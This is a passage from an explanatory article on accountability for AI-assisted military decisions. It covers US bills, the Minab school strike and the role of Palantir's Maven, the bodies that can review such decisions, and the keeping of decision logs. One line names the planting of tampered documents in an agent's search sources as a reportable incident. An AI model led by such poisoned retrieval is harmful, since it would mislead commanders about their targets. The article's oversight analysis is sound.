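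The bill would also require an accountable person, or chain of people, for each application. These people would need training, the authority to stop the system and, as far as technically feasible, the information to understand its important recommendations. The bill does not separately require that they have enough time to use that information, one of the conditions raised at the September hearing on military AI.

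Companies that supply frontier models would have to report some security incidents within 72 hours and newly discovered dangerous behaviour within seven days. Reportable incidents would include tampering with the documents an agent searches, so a planted picture of the bridge might trigger a report, but a genuine but outdated picture would not.

### The defence act

The annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon, is the most likely way for such a rule to become law. The House version for fiscal 2027 would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's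 version calls for a department-wide system for deploying and using agentic AI. The proposals under negotiation also include a pilot on attributing human authorisation and a policy on AI that influences decisions to use force.

The pilot may be the most useful of these for a staff, if it links each action to the person who had authority to approve it. Incident reporting is limited because it starts only when somebody notices an incident. If the port's bridge had held, the headquarters would have had nothing to report, and the agents would have kept using undated pictures.

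None of this is law yet. The House passed its version on 22 July in a nearly party-line vote, after Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. By early December, negotiators were in the final stages and expected to attach the act to a stopgap funding bill, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step on a bill that might include the act. Its text was still under negotiation, and government funding was due to run out on 11 December, as Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*. The main dispute is over money for the war, so whether the AI provisions survive could have little to do with AI.

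### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The officials described outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, too much reliance on AI, and cuts to the units that protect civilians, and said those units never reviewed the site.

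The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite pictures showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. The article also reports that in 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Later reviews of the building did not lead anyone to update that database.

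AI was part of the wider targeting process. Palantir's Maven system generated courses of action for strike units, including their direction of attack and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *The Washington Post* reported that the system helped generate and prioritise targets. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Adm. Cooper of Central Command says humans kept the final authority.

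Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Each party seems to have thought someone else was responsible for checking the intelligence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people rather than the technology, which is consistent with the software working as designed and users expecting more of it.

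Three sources gave CNN an account that is hard to reconcile with this one. They said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the report. Better software or training would be the remedy if staff waited for a warning that never came, but if they dismissed warnings, whoever allowed that is responsible for fixing the problem. Both accounts could be true, for example if the platform flagged the age of an entry but could not detect that the building had become a school.

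A log of alerts, with the time of each and the name of the person who closed it, would largely settle the matter. It is not publicly known whether such a log exists. Several other points are also unknown:

- whether an AI system first proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only displayed it;
- what the people who approved the strike could see about the age of the intelligence;
- how long they had to look at it;
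- which of Maven's outputs and screens Central Command saved.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The Pentagon has not released the investigation report, which is the most likely place for an answer.

Other records did exist, including the satellite pictures and the analyst's 2019 note, which were available years before the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately after the strike that it had hit the site of the school. Even a perfect record of Maven's work would not have contained the note, because the note never reached the database that fed Maven. Provenance links lead back only to the sources a system received. To find out what it should have received, an investigator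 needs the authority to search the records of other offices.

### Who can look

Any of several people or bodies might review a decision like the one at the port, and they would not see the same things.

| Reviewer | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commander and higher headquarters | Nearly everything, within hours | They may be reviewing their own decisions |
| Military lawyer | The options, the legal agent's answer and, on request, the sources | Advises the commander and usually can't order an inquiry |
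| Investigating officer | Logs, messages and witnesses | The appointing command sets the task and receives the report |
| Inspector general | By law, almost all of the department's records | The defence secretary can halt work on some sensitive subjects |
| Congress | Reports, classified briefings and testimony | Depends on what the department hands over, and when |
| Courts | Evidence that a judge orders someone to produce | Few civil cases about military operations get that far |
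| Allies | Their own data and whatever the headquarters shared | The headquarters controls the rest |
| Outside investigators | Public imagery, video and witnesses | They can't see internal screens or logs |

Of those listed, only the military lawyer and the commander's own chain are normally present before the decision. At the port, the lawyer could ask for the date of the picture while the buses were still parked. But the lawyer is unlikely to read the agents' messages to one another without a reason, and "bridge open" does not provide one.

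After a disaster, an investigating officer usually reviews the records. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Minab strike, with plans to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried it out, Michigan Public (2026) reported. It appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead the investigation, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. The review was therefore not fully independent, even with an outside investigator, because the command under investigation still controlled the report.

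An inspector general is further removed from the chain of command. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, but the law requires that Congress be told. The office's independence also depends on how independent its holder feels. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration fired inspectors general and in 2025 ended a civilian-protection programme that had called for mapping the locations of civilians before an attack. Officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed. These officials knew the programme, and some may have wanted to defend it, but Minab was the kind of site that such mapping should identify.

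Congress has so far had little success in obtaining the findings on the Minab school strike. Lawmakers demanded them in July, and more than 70 Democrats wrote again in October. By then, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that they meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, but officials familiar with it said it was nearly complete.

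The House version of the defence act would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Senate draft also seeks to compel its release. Under the House wording, the Pentagon could postpone the deadline indefinitely by not declaring the report complete. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would prevent this.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Committee majorities can issue subpoenas, which have more force than letters from a minority, but they can obtain Maven's alerts only if someone saved them.

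Courts can judge a named officer more easily than a planning system. A court-martial can examine evidence and witnesses in detail, but its job is to decide whether the accused committed an offence. Families can sue the government, but American law bars many claims that arise from combat or events abroad, and the government can withhold state secrets. An ally whose citizens were on the buses could hold its own inquiry, but would need the port headquarters to share the log.

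Outsiders can still establish a great deal about a strike. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, keeps a public record of the Minab strike that lists the location, the weapons allegedly used and at least 157 dead. In a non-binding report, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the town of Lamerd. Both bodies could show that the building was a school without Maven's log, but they cannot show why American officers believed otherwise.

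A finished inquiry may also fail to satisfy the people it concerns. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, in an attack with no known connection to AI. The Army's report was nearly 400 heavily redacted pages long, and the Army briefed families on it without publishing it, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Some relatives said they learned little, and a surviving officer took a complaint directly to Congress. The HALO Act would extend whistleblower protections to anyone who builds, assesses or uses military AI. These people can report things that were not logged, such as a conversation or a disabled alert.

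### Secrecy, speed and blame

The reasons for keeping these records are partly to provide justice for the people harmed and partly to prevent the next mistake. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, and that Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A command can evidently learn from a report without publishing it. But Maven has users across the armed forces, and staffs elsewhere may have the same gap between an analyst's note and a planning database, which they can look for only if somebody tells them what went wrong.

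Secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads a record like the Minab file, but a much weaker reason not to keep it or to withhold it from cleared inspectors and committee members. The Pentagon could also publish some facts at little risk, such as whether the software displayed a warning and whether staff had time to read it. Any stored record can still leak, and a detailed one does more damage if it leaks.

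The objection about speed applies more to review than to recording, which takes software almost no time. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, and no command will find that many hours during the first day of a war. It could instead review every known failure and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a command that reviews only failures will never learn how often its staff dismissed the same warning without consequence.

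Officers worry instead that the record will be used against whoever gave the final approval. At the port, the clearest line in the log is "commander approved route B, screen open for 94 seconds", but the log may not show who stored the picture without a date. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the commander's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At Minab, punishing only the officer who approved the strike would leave the database unconnected.

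The two Senate bills treat this problem differently. The HALO Act holds the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system accountable, whatever the AI contributed. That stops senior leaders from blaming subordinates, but it could also make a general responsible for a decision they never saw. Gillibrand's bill allows for a chain of decision-makers, which is fairer when several people shaped the outcome but makes it easier for each of them to avoid responsibility. A good record helps under either bill if it names the people responsible for the earlier steps, including the owner of each database and anyone who switched off a warning. Contracts should do the same for suppliers, so that responsibility for checking the data is assigned before a strike.

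The US Air Force can partly address the fear of blame by holding two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak openly, and the service can't use their statements to discipline them. A separate accident board gathers evidence for legal and public use. If a headquarters did the same after a failure involving agents, the port's chief planner might admit to having doubted the picture. The promise would cover only what the planner told the safety board. Factual evidence goes to both boards, so a prosecutor could still obtain the log entry showing who accepted the bridge assumption at 05:00.
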